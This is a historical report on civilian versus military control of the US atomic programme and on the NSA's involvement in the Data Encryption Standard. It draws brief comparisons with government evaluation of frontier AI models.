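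The Act gave the military other roles in the atomic program. The director of the commission's Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and the president could order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Groves had objected to civilian custody of the bombs. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military had custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon from the Eisenhower administration onward.

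With the amendment in place, opposition in the Senate collapsed. The Senate debated and passed the bill by voice vote in little more than two hours, TIME reported. The House passed it by 265 votes to 79 on July 20, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but only after adding a seat for a military representative. Vandenberg had written the main concession to the military, but in the negotiations between the two chambers he led the senators who insisted on an all-civilian commission. The House gave way, as TIME described. Without Vandenberg, McMahon might well have ended up with a general among the commissioners, or with no law that year. Truman signed the Act on August 1.

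The Act does not explicitly require commissioners to be civilians. It requires the nine members of the scientific advisory committee to come "from civilian life", but for commissioners it only forbids holding any other job. An older law, Section 1222 of the Revised Statutes, barred serving Army officers from civil office. This was presumably the 1870 principle that Truman had in mind. The Act waived that rule only for the director of the Division of Military Application. The commission's civilian character thus depended on a general rule that Congress could waive for any post.

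### Restricted Data

Congress dropped McMahon's distinction between basic and technical information. Senators found the line too hard to draw, and Congress decided that atomic weapons, power and science were largely inseparable. Section 10 of the Act put all three into a new legal category, Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. The category excluded only data that the commission decided it could publish without harming national security.

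In July 1945 Bush complained that the War Department's draft censored too broadly. He suggested that the law permit any publication that did not endanger national security. The Act reversed that presumption by making information within the definition secret until the commission released it, even if nobody in the government had looked at it.

Restricted Data is restricted from the moment someone creates it, so officials later described it as "born classified". Other government information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should. The Restricted Data category still exists, and it affects who can test AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons.

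Historians differ over how far Congress meant the rule to go. Quist treats it as following directly from the definition, and adds that the information need not belong to the government. Wellerstein, more cautiously, finds the law vague about data that private citizens produced by themselves, although many people at the time thought it covered even a privately invented bomb. In a passage from his book *Restricted Data* quoted in a Physics World review, he writes only that the statute was "open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information was "born secret". The words "all data" favour Quist's reading, but Congress never explained how it reconciled that reading with freedom of the press.

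The Act's prison sentences were also heavier than those the scientists had protested against in the May-Johnson bill, which had threatened ten years, though its maximum fine was lower, at $20,000. Passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could carry twenty years in prison. If the intent was to injure the United States, the sentence could be life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it. The penalties for disclosure applied only to people who intended such harm or advantage, or had reason to believe it would follow, so a scientist who was merely careless did not face them. Prosecution also required the express direction of the Attorney General.

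The secrecy extended to staff and allies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of prospective employees before the commission could hire them, with exceptions for emergencies and for people who had already worked on the Manhattan Project. The same checks applied to contractors' employees who needed Restricted Data. The commission could not exchange information with other countries, even about industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This restriction caused a serious rift with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

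The Act also used patent law to protect secrecy. A patent normally requires the inventor to publish the invention, so the Act abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. Some members of the House objected. Byron Miller, who helped write the law, recalled in *A Law Is Passed* (1948) that Senator Eugene Millikin studied their objections and concluded that only the Senate's version could preserve the secrecy the rest of the Act required. Millikin defended that version in a 90-minute speech, according to Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, which quotes Miller's passage.

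The scientists did make gains in how research was organized. The Act directed the commission to support work at universities and other private institutions, as Bush had asked in July 1945. The commission's research contracts could not restrict publication beyond what the law already prohibited. Conant had wanted universities to be free to experiment below some quantitative limit. The Act included a version of this: it did not require the commission to own research facilities too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. A physicist could therefore expect more money and less military supervision than under wartime rules, but still needed the commission's permission to publish much of the research it funded.

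The move to civilian control settled little for the Pennsylvania physicists. The commission took over from the Army in January 1947 and inherited their manuscript. William Parsons, the naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight, obtained the early draft containing the passage on implosion, unaware that the physicists had agreed to remove it. He thought the draft flagrantly violated the new law and feared that the commissioners could be held liable if they let it be published.

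## Did civilian control make atomic oversight open and independent?

The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American atomic programme from January 1947 until Congress voted in 1974 to break it up. In the early years, civilian custody of the bombs let presidents limit how many the armed forces held. Civilian control did much less for openness. The commission kept some findings secret because they might have led to lawsuits or bad publicity. It also judged the safety of bomb tests and reactors that it was promoting.

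### Who held the bombs

At a White House meeting in April 1947, Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 atomic bombs, none of them assembled. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly secret Pentagon study, describes the meeting. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the bombs, and its first chairman, David Lilienthal, intended to keep them in its custody.

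That November General Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, told Lilienthal that the services could be ready to use the bombs at any time only if they had custody of them. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. He also pointed out that inspecting the bombs taught scientists how to improve them. The officers answered that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never handled, and that splitting control between two organizations risked confusion in a crisis. Bradbury had a good case in 1948, but it rested partly on soldiers' lack of training, which the military could fix.

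In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe while the bombs stayed in the United States. On July 21 James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to transfer custody of the bombs to the military. Truman refused and declared publicly that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities". In his reply to Forrestal he cited public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements, and the world situation. He had also told Forrestal that they might reconsider the question after the autumn elections, so principle was probably not his only reason.

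Even without a transfer of custody, soldiers soon did most of the work. By 1950 a permanent storage site code-named Baker had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision. The commission had no plan to staff its sites differently. At least one commissioner thought the commission's custody was "an empty concept".

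The formal transfers began during the Korean War. In the summer of 1950 Truman let the armed forces store bombs without their nuclear cores in Britain, on Guam and on an aircraft carrier. In April 1951 he approved the first transfer of nuclear components. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as the commission's chairman, found out about the military's request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had decided before they met. The weapons went to the Air Force on Guam in June. The chairman could therefore advise the president on custody only if the president asked.

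Eisenhower approved more transfers from 1953, but in 1955 he kept weapons of more than 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, in the commission's custody. Its civilian employees had to accompany them to bomber bases and onto ships. This proved impractical at sea, and from 1956 the commission appointed the commanding officers as its custodians. The largest bombs on a ship were then formally in civilian custody, but the captain held them, as he would have under Navy custody.

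In 1959 Eisenhower also gave the military the large weapons, which left it with about 82% of a stockpile that had grown to more than 12,000. By the 1966 fiscal year the commission's share had fallen to 1,800 weapons, or about 6%. Glenn Seaborg, its chairman, proposed giving up the rest, because the commission was already storing them at military sites and could cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

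The best defence of this arrangement is that each decision went to an elected civilian. The armed forces needed a presidential order to take custody of a bomb, and presidents did not always grant their requests. In 1952, Truman declined to approve storage in some foreign countries because he doubted their stability. Eisenhower personally reviewed and signed each authorization to deploy weapons away from the main stockpile.

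But he also weakened the check. Under a procedure he approved in April 1956, all finished weapons would pass to the military without a further order from him if certain senior commanders declared a defence emergency. He also gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. Under a revised procedure in 1960, only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, or someone above them could order the transfer. By then, missiles and alert bombers had cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes, and a civilian with a key could have delayed a launch whether or not the president wanted it.

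### Nevada fallout and the sheep

The commission began testing bombs in the open air in Nevada in 1951. It was also the main official source of information about whether the tests were dangerous, and it consistently offered reassurance. In a booklet distributed near the test site in 1957, it told residents that their best course was not to worry about fallout, the radioactive dust left by a nuclear explosion.

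The Atomic Energy Commission had already faced a serious dispute over whether radiation from its tests had helped kill sheep. Between March and June 1953 it set off 11 explosions while 11,710 sheep were grazing north and east of the test site. That spring and summer, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died, according to the Utah federal district court's decision in *Bulloch v. United States* (1982). Three of the first veterinarians to investigate, Robert Veenstra of the Army, Monroe Holmes of the Public Health Service and Robert Thompsett, a commission contractor, thought radiation had contributed to the deaths. They had to rely on surviving sheep because the carcasses were gone when they arrived.

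The commission had further studies done, mostly at its own laboratories. On October 27, 1953, it brought the investigators together at Los Alamos to review the results. A commission official who served as the meeting's secretary drafted a short report saying that the "preponderance of evidence" was against fallout as the cause of the sheep deaths, and those present signed it. The three veterinarians still had strong objections, according to the Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah* (2015). In January 1954 the commission announced that it was "evident" that radioactivity had not killed the sheep. Two other federal agencies agreed, but Utah's health department reviewed the report without endorsing it. The commission's public conclusion was more confident than the evidence at Los Alamos had supported.

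The ranchers sued, and before the trial they asked the government whether anyone involved in the investigation disagreed with its reports. The government replied that it was not aware of anyone "who now disagrees", which left out people who had disagreed earlier. In the original *Bulloch v. United States* (1956), Judge Christensen found the commission negligent because it had given no warnings and had not tried to find out where the herds were. But the ranchers lost because he accepted the government's expert testimony that radiation had not caused the deaths. Two of the three experts who had first suspected radiation had by then changed their minds. During the trial, the judge doubted that scientists would hide the cause of the deaths when people in the same area might be in danger.

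Congressional hearings in 1979 revived the case, and in 1982 the same judge set aside his earlier judgment, concluding that government representatives had deceived him and committed fraud on the court. He also found that, within months of the 1954 public announcement, some of the commission's representatives were trying to discourage lawsuits and improve the government's chances of winning any that were filed. They believed the country needed the tests to continue without interference from judges or public opinion.

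A panel of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed his finding in *Bulloch v. United States* (1983), and a larger bench of the court reversed it again in *Bulloch v. United States* (1985), with two of the seven judges dissenting. The majority held that the ranchers already had all the relevant data in 1956, including the veterinarians' successive reports. The ranchers had also called Holmes as their own witness. The law defines fraud on the court narrowly, as corruption of the court itself, such as an attempt to influence a judge. False statements or perjury by a party do not count. The majority added that the ranchers had not proved any other kind of fraud.

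Scientists had real grounds to dispute whether fallout killed the sheep. At Hanford, the commission's plutonium plant in Washington State, ewes that ate radioactive material developed thyroid damage. The experts did not find this damage in the Utah ewes, and blamed cold weather, malnutrition and disease. But in both groups, lambs had been born weak and died young. This evidence is too mixed to conclude that the commission knew fallout had killed the sheep and lied about it. The case does show that the commission investigated its own tests, largely in its own laboratories, and had an interest in the answer.

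People who lived downwind fared little better in court. Nearly 1,200 plaintiffs sued over some 500 deaths and injuries that they blamed on the Nevada tests, according to the Tenth Circuit's 1987 opinion. The court ruled against them, holding that the law does not allow suits over the government's policy decisions. Congress passed a compensation scheme for fallout victims in 1990, but a House committee had removed the part that would have paid the ranchers, according to Deseret News' *Justice Still Eludes Sheep Ranchers* (1990).

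### Experiments on patients

The evidence about medical secrecy is stronger because the officials wrote down their reasons. By early 1947 doctors working for the atomic programme had injected 17 patients with plutonium to study how the body distributes and excretes it. They did not expect the injections to help the patients. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the Army project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the cases, arguing that the current rules allowed it.

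The new civilian commission overruled him. In February 1947 one of its declassification officers warned of a "devastating lawsuit", and by the end of March the report was restricted again. *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of the 1995 report by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, documents both events. In July a declassification officer at a commission laboratory reported that the directors of the laboratory's biology and health divisions saw no harm to the national interest in releasing the restricted report, but the commission still refused.

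The commission had made the policy general on April 17, when Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote on its behalf that it should release no document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He wanted such documents marked secret, according to Deseret News' *Smoking Gun Targets Radiation Tests* (1994). The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that staff responsible for insurance and public relations reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949. One medical adviser proposed treating a paper as unclassified only if, among other things, it would not cause "mass hysteria" or lead to claims against the commission.

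The commission publicly claimed to limit scientific secrecy to matters of national security. Officials gave that explanation for decades, according to Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994). Some may have believed it, because they thought a public outcry could shut down programmes the country needed. But that reasoning lets an agency treat almost any embarrassment as a threat to national security.

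In the same month as Haywood's memorandum, Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, set new ethical rules. Experiments had to have some prospect of helping the patient, and two doctors had to certify the patient's consent. None of the 17 injections met either condition, so the new rules made the old experiments more embarrassing to disclose. When Robert Stone, a doctor in San Francisco, asked to publish his research, Wilson told him that reports on human experiments would remain classified "except where the experimenter is the subject", according to The Spokesman-Review.

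The secrecy can't be blamed simply on civilians or on soldiers. Haywood was a colonel, and the commission had inherited much of its staff and many of its security policies from the Army, but a veteran of the Army project had recommended releasing the plutonium report. As a new agency, the commission had a reputation to build and could expect to be sued for what its predecessor had done, which gave it reasons for secrecy that had little to do with whether civilians or soldiers were in charge.

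The policy eased from about 1950. The government rarely classified research on human subjects after that, and by 1955 less than 5% of the commission's medical programme was secret. Older material came out more slowly. Doctors completed a full report on the plutonium injections in 1950, and it became the basis for safety procedures throughout the industry, but the public could not get it until 1971. The easing also did not extend fully to information about radiation released into the environment. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials had concealed information about such releases partly for reasons other than national security.

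### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors by letting private companies build and own them under licence. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* describes the aim as protecting the public without requirements so heavy that they would inhibit the industry's growth. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) considers these duties closely linked but incompatible within one agency. Walker and Wellock both worked as historians for the regulator that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, which might incline them to stress its faults, but their judgment is a common one.

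Having the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate nuclear power was more sensible in 1954 than it later seemed. Hardly anyone outside the commission and its contractors knew how a reactor worked, so a separate regulator would have had to recruit from the same small group. Companies would not invest without technical help, and they wanted to know what safety rules to expect.

The conflict appeared within two years, when a group of companies applied in 1956 to build a fast breeder reactor, an experimental type that produces more fuel than it uses, near Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure it could operate there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the advisers' letter confidential. Congress saw that expert advice does little to restrain an agency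 that can hide it, so in 1957 it required the commission to publish such reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application.

The commission was more open about accidents at first. In 1957 it published a study by its own Brookhaven National Laboratory of the worst accident a large power reactor might have. The estimates went as high as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Congress was then considering a law to limit the industry's liability for accidents, and the figures showed why private insurers would not cover the risk by themselves.

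When that law came up for renewal, the commission asked Brookhaven for an update. Companies were by then planning much larger reactors, and in the draft calculations of 1964–65 an accident could kill about 45,000 people. According to one document, it could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The commission decided not to publish. Seaborg told Congress in 1965 that the damage could be substantially greater than the 1957 estimate, but he left out the numbers, and Congress renewed the law that year. The commission released the papers only in 1973, when critics of nuclear power were threatening to sue for them.

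The technical argument for caution about publishing the study was that readers might mistake an extreme possibility for a forecast, because the study assumed that the safety systems had failed and nobody could yet calculate how likely that was. But the same objection applied to the 1957 study, which the commission had published with an explanation. By 1965 the commission had an industry to protect. The long delay also made the figures look more sinister than they would have if the commission had published them with a similar explanation.

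Congress oversaw the commission mainly through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had equal numbers of senators and representatives. The commission had to keep the committee fully informed, and unlike most joint committees, this one could write legislation. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) includes it among the groups that significantly shaped early regulation.

The committee's closeness to the programme had advantages, because members who followed secret matters for years could ask hard questions. At a hearing in February 1960, they pressed officials about American nuclear weapons on allied fighter aircraft. Chet Holifield, the acting chairman, was willing to accept that the United States had custody of a weapon while the aircraft was on the ground under guard, but not after the aircraft had taken off.

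The committee was less detached about nuclear power. Its leaders wanted reactors built quickly and often complained that the commission was too slow. Most other members of Congress lacked the clearances and staff to challenge the committee, so the promoters of nuclear power supervised one another. Brian Balogh argues in *Chain Reaction* (1991) that disagreements among the government's own experts, which the commission had long contained, eventually reached the public and gave critics their arguments. On his account, outside scrutiny came more from rival experts than from the official overseers.

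By the early 1970s critics were attacking the commission over radiation limits, reactor safety and its treatment of the environment. The 1973 oil crisis also created support for a single agency to develop new sources of energy. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. The act gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, reactor development and the weapons programme to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Congress then abolished the Joint Committee as well.

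The split removed the clearest conflict of interest in civilian nuclear power, since the people who licensed reactors no longer had to promote them. The weapons laboratories did not get a comparable independent regulator. In 1997 the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Responsible Openness* concluded that decades of secrecy had made people suspicious of the Energy Department and undermined its ability to do its work.

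The old arrangement also did much to open a commercial nuclear industry. In 1954 no American company could own a reactor, and twenty years later about fifty commercial reactors were running. An agency under military control would probably have opened the industry more slowly, since it would have had less reason to share designs and train civilian engineers. But the commission's eagerness to develop the industry, which helped it succeed, also made it a poor judge of the results.

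### How far the comparison with AI goes

The commission owned the materials and the laboratories and controlled most of the knowledge, so when it assessed fallout or decided whether to release a medical report, it was judging its own work. A government evaluator of frontier AI examines a company's product, so it has less reason to fear that a bad result will expose its own misconduct. The risk would be closer to the commission's if the same department were also using the model in secret or had staked its reputation on the company's success.

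Commercial reactors are a better parallel because the commission judged designs that private companies had paid for and wanted to use. But companies needed the commission's permission to build a reactor, whereas AI testing is voluntary. Reactors also took years to build, which gave inspectors and critics time to object, while the government gets a covered model for at most 30 days.

The dispute over physical custody is the part of the atomic history that applies least to AI. Truman kept the bombs from the military in 1948 by leaving them with a civilian agency, which worked because only one organization at a time could hold a given bomb. The NSA, CAISI and the developer can each have a copy of the same model, so giving one to a civilian agency would not keep the model from the military.

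The commission also had easier access to experts than today's AI evaluators do. In 1947 most Americans who understood bomb design worked, or had worked, for the government or its contractors. The people who know most about a new AI model usually work for the company that built it, so an evaluator has to recruit them, learn from them or find out independently what they have missed.

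## What did the NSA do to the Data Encryption Standard?

In the early 1970s hardly anyone outside the NSA could judge whether a cipher was safe. When the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the civilian agency now called NIST, wanted a cipher for government and public use, it asked the NSA to examine the candidates. NBS issued the resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The NSA helped strengthen the cipher's internal tables against an attack the public did not know about. It also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break for anyone who could afford a large enough machine. The NSA did not explain either change at the time.

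### Keys and S-boxes

A cipher uses fixed rules to turn a readable message into an unreadable one. The rules of DES are public, and its security depends on the key, a secret string of bits (ones and zeros) that controls how the rules apply to a message. The sender and the receiver use the same key. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2<sup>56</sup> possible keys, or about 72,000 trillion. An attacker with no better method can use a brute-force attack, trying the keys one after another until the message becomes readable.

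DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and then, in each of 16 rounds, scrambles one half with part of the key and combines the result with the other half. The scrambling depends on eight substitution boxes, or S-boxes, which are fixed tables that each replace six bits with four. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that the S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of the cipher and that DES would be trivial to break without them. A careless or dishonest designer could choose tables that let an attacker break the cipher with far less work than brute force.

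### How IBM's cipher became the standard

A 1965 law had made NBS responsible for federal computer standards, and in May 1973 NBS invited the public to submit ciphers. It received few responses, none of them suitable. Thomas Johnson, who wrote a top-secret history for the NSA, reports that the NSA had agreed to devise a cipher if nothing acceptable appeared, and that it then started on one. But in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), Dickie George, an NSA official who had served on one of the evaluation teams, recalled that the NSA decided early on not to submit a cipher: "We felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust". The two accounts are compatible if the NSA designed a cipher and kept it in reserve.

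IBM already had a cipher called Lucifer, which it had supplied to Lloyds Bank in London after the bank asked in 1971 how to protect messages from cash machines. When the NSA learned that Walter Tuchman's team at IBM was adapting Lucifer for general use, it gave Tuchman a security clearance and began working with him. IBM submitted the new version after NBS repeated its invitation in August 1974. NBS then asked the NSA to evaluate the cipher, which the NSA had helped to improve.

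Some of the NBS computer security staff had come from the NSA, according to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. One of them was Dennis Branstad, who coordinated the DES project.

People inside the NSA disagreed about helping NBS at all. A good public cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the telephone calls of the American government and defence companies. The second concern prevailed, and the staff turned to what Johnson calls "minimizing the damage". They hoped that a single influential standard would drive out competing ciphers and leave the NSA with fewer to worry about. They also asked whether a cipher could resist every attack except a massive brute-force search using very sophisticated and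 expensive equipment.

In March 1975 NBS published the proposed cipher in full, but without the reasons for its design. Critics soon suspected that the key was too short and that the S-boxes contained a backdoor.

### The key length

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, thought the key was just short enough for an intelligence agency to find by trying every possibility. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls first estimating that a $650 million machine could break the cipher in a week. By the time he and Hellman published their paper in June 1977, the estimate had fallen to $20 million and a day. Hellman had described the design to NBS in a letter of October 1975: a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, for a total of a trillion keys a second.

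Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so eight extra bits multiply the work by 256. The last column of the table scales Hellman's $20 million in proportion, which ignores the cost of designing the machine.

| Key length | Number of keys | Full search at a trillion keys a second | Cost of a machine that searches them all in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | Under 5 minutes | About $78,000 |
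| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 20 hours | $20 million |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | About 213 days | About $5.1 billion |

On average the attacker finds the key halfway through the search, so a 56-bit key would last about ten hours. Smid and Branstad's 1988 account of the project, *The Data Encryption Standard*, quotes the critics as saying that eight more bits would "appear to outstrip even the intelligence agencies' budgets", while eight fewer would expose the cipher to almost any organization of reasonable size.

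NBS officials replied that a brute-force attack with their existing machinery would take 17,000 years. That is about 134,000 keys a second, so they were describing a different machine from Hellman's. At an NBS workshop on the question in August 1976, most participants accepted the critics' view of the price, estimating that a special-purpose machine would cost $10 million to $12 million. They disagreed with them mainly about the speed, expecting the machine to take two to ten years to build and then six months to ten years to search all the keys.

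The defenders of 56 bits had reasonable arguments. The standard was for unclassified data, and the vendors and users who came to the workshops thought the key would be adequate for 10 to 15 years. They also worried that a different key length would prevent them from exporting their products. Gilmore (2011) reports in *Paul Baran & the history of DES* that NSA staff told the Stanford critics at a taped meeting that the key would never be the weakest part of a real system. Gilmore, a campaigner for strong encryption, considers this argument self-serving. But as late as 1988, Smid and Branstad wrote that an attacker could get around most security systems for much less than the tens of millions of dollars needed to break DES.

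However, the same vendors and users agreed that a longer key would have cost little more. Critics also pointed out that some data would stay sensitive for longer than the five years between official reviews of the standard, and that a widely used cipher would be hard to replace. Users could partly make up for the short key by encrypting each message three times with different keys. NBS and Tuchman knew this but did not stress it in public, according to NIST's retrospective, *Data Encryption Standard*.

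The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the complaints and published a short unclassified summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, in April 1978. The summary states that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", and that IBM made all the relevant decisions and agreed that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. A careful reader could therefore tell that the NSA had argued for a shorter key, but not how short a key it wanted or why.

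According to Johnson, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. He places this among the agency's efforts to limit the damage to its own eavesdropping. He mentions only the NSA and IBM in the bargain, although NBS would issue the standard. Johnson is a credible source here because he was writing for readers with security clearances and had little reason to flatter the agency in public. The National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008) quotes the historian Matthew Aid praising the "refreshing openness and honesty" of Johnson's work.

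Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) dates the declassification of this evidence to 2009, about 35 years after the NSA's review. In an earlier release of the same history, the NSA left the compromise on 56 bits legible but blacked out the request for 48. In a 1979 speech, the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the charge of tampering with DES to weaken it "totally false". He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was to protect people and companies from their competitors, but not from a country that made a dedicated effort to break the cipher. George still maintained in 2011 that the NSA had seen no need to change anything except the S-boxes. He may have meant only the design that IBM formally submitted, but his remark is hard to reconcile with Johnson's account.

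Inman's aim also fits the 56-bit key better than the 48-bit key the NSA first asked for. By Hellman's figures, many of the competitors that the standard was supposed to keep out could have afforded to break a 48-bit key. A 56-bit key kept most of them out for years and left governments with a chance of getting in.

### The S-boxes

The second suspicion was harder to test. Whoever chose the tables might know a shortcut, or "trap door", that let them read messages while everyone else had to use brute force. According to the National Bureau of Standards, mathematicians at the second workshop, in September 1976, discussed the fact that the S-boxes did not look random. IBM would not reveal all its design rules because, IBM said, the NSA had asked it to keep some of them secret. Tuchman said at one of the workshops that he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not previously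 known about, but this offered little reassurance without a description of the requirement.

The Senate committee reported that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design. But the committee published no technical evidence, so the critics could not verify its findings.

The evidence came from Eli Biham and Adi Shamir of Israel's Weizmann Institute, who had no part in the original project. Around 1990 they published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions, under the same secret key, of two messages that differ in a few known places, and tracks the differences instead of the messages. DES mixes in the key by flipping a message bit wherever the key has a one. The same key flips the same bits in both messages, so the differences between them stay the same. The attacker therefore knows what differences enter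 an S-box without knowing the key.

The S-box then turns each input difference into one of 16 possible output differences. Each input difference can come from 32 pairs of inputs. If the S-box spread these pairs evenly, each output difference would come from two of them, but real S-boxes are uneven. For one input difference in DES, eight of the 32 pairs give the same output difference. The attacker guesses that the most likely differences occur in each round. If the final encrypted messages differ in the expected way, the guess was probably right, and the attacker can start to work out bits of the key.

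*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, described an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer and a 15-round version faster than brute force. They later extended the attack to all 16 rounds, but it needed too many messages to be practical.

In 1994, Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, explained why. His team had known about the attack since at least 1974 and had built the cipher to resist it. Under one rule, no more than eight of the 32 pairs could give the same output difference, so an attacker could guess an S-box's output difference correctly at most one time in four. Other rules made the differences spread to many S-boxes, so the attacker had to guess correctly many times in a row. The best remaining pattern gets through two rounds with a probability of about 1 in 234. The attacker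 must get it through 12 rounds, and the chance of succeeding six times in a row is about 1 in 160 trillion. Biham and Shamir calculated that the attack would need roughly 160 trillion messages. The owner's own machine would have to encrypt every one of them, whereas a brute-force attacker can use their own computers.

The irregularities that had worried the mathematicians in 1976 were therefore at least partly a defence. Hellman and his colleagues had found several of the design rules that year by studying the published tables, but could not tell what the rules were for. Coppersmith writes that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. Publishing the rules would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

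Coppersmith acknowledges that he was defending his own work, but anyone can check the published tables against his rules. His paper does not prove that DES has no trap door of any kind. The best evidence that it has none is that nobody has found one, although DES became the most closely studied cipher in the world. DES was less well protected against linear cryptanalysis, an attack that the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui had just developed. Coppersmith could not recall any rule aimed specifically at that attack, though one of the rules helped. In practice, the attack was still harder than brute force.

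The NSA's share of the credit is less clear. George said "we had to change the S-boxes", and Johnson describes the NSA and IBM strengthening the S-boxes together. Coppersmith says only that the NSA gave technical advice. According to NIST's retrospective, the NSA recommended changes and IBM made them. All four sources agree that the changes made DES stronger.

Strengthening the S-boxes and shortening the key were consistent with each other. The stronger S-boxes closed shortcuts that a clever attacker with little money might have found, so brute force became the best attack, and the shorter key put brute force within reach of a government with a large budget. The secret review protected users from most attackers and exposed them to a few. Outsiders learned the reason for the S-boxes about twenty years after the design, and the full story of the key about fifteen years after that. The critics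 had been right about the key, which they could assess with simple arithmetic, but apparently wrong about the S-boxes, where they had to guess at the designers' motives.

Secrecy also did harm beyond DES, because companies that designed other ciphers in the 1980s did not know they had to defend against differential cryptanalysis. From 1988 on, researchers used methods of this kind to break versions of FEAL, a cipher proposed by the Japanese telephone company NTT. Such ignorance was useful to an agency that reads foreign messages, but it also affected any American company that designed its own cipher.

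### The machine of 1998

Computer chips became faster and cheaper, while the key stayed at 56 bits. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. In 1997 a loose group of volunteers broke a DES message in about five months by sharing the search among computers across the internet, and early the next year another group did it in 39 days. Spies have to work in secret, so neither group's method would suit them.

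Officials continued to claim that governments could not break DES, or that breaking one message would take months on computer networks costing millions of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. It connected an ordinary personal computer to an array of custom chips and cost less than $250,000, including the design. On July 15, 1998, it found the key to a test message set by the security company RSA after 56 hours of searching. The decrypted message read, "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". NIST had begun work the year before on a successor with keys of those lengths, and it chose the new standard through an open competition.

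The machine tried about 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after covering roughly a quarter of the possible keys. A full search would have taken nine and a half days. At the same speed, trying every 48-bit key would have taken less than an hour, and trying every 64-bit key would have taken more than six years.

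## Why did Congress take civilian computer security away from the NSA, and did it work?

In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA's director authority over the security of civilian as well as classified government computers. Congress feared that an intelligence agency would keep too much secret and neglect civilian needs, so in the Computer Security Act of 1987 it gave the civilian work to the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year. The NSA lost its formal authority but kept its influence, because NIST had few staff, relied on the NSA's knowledge of ciphers, and in 1989 signed an agreement that let the NSA delay NIST's projects. The best-known result was the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher. NIST issued it as a civilian standard, but few people outside the government bought it.

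### The attempt to review academic papers

The NSA first tried to influence what academics published. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. This lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical version, called RSA.

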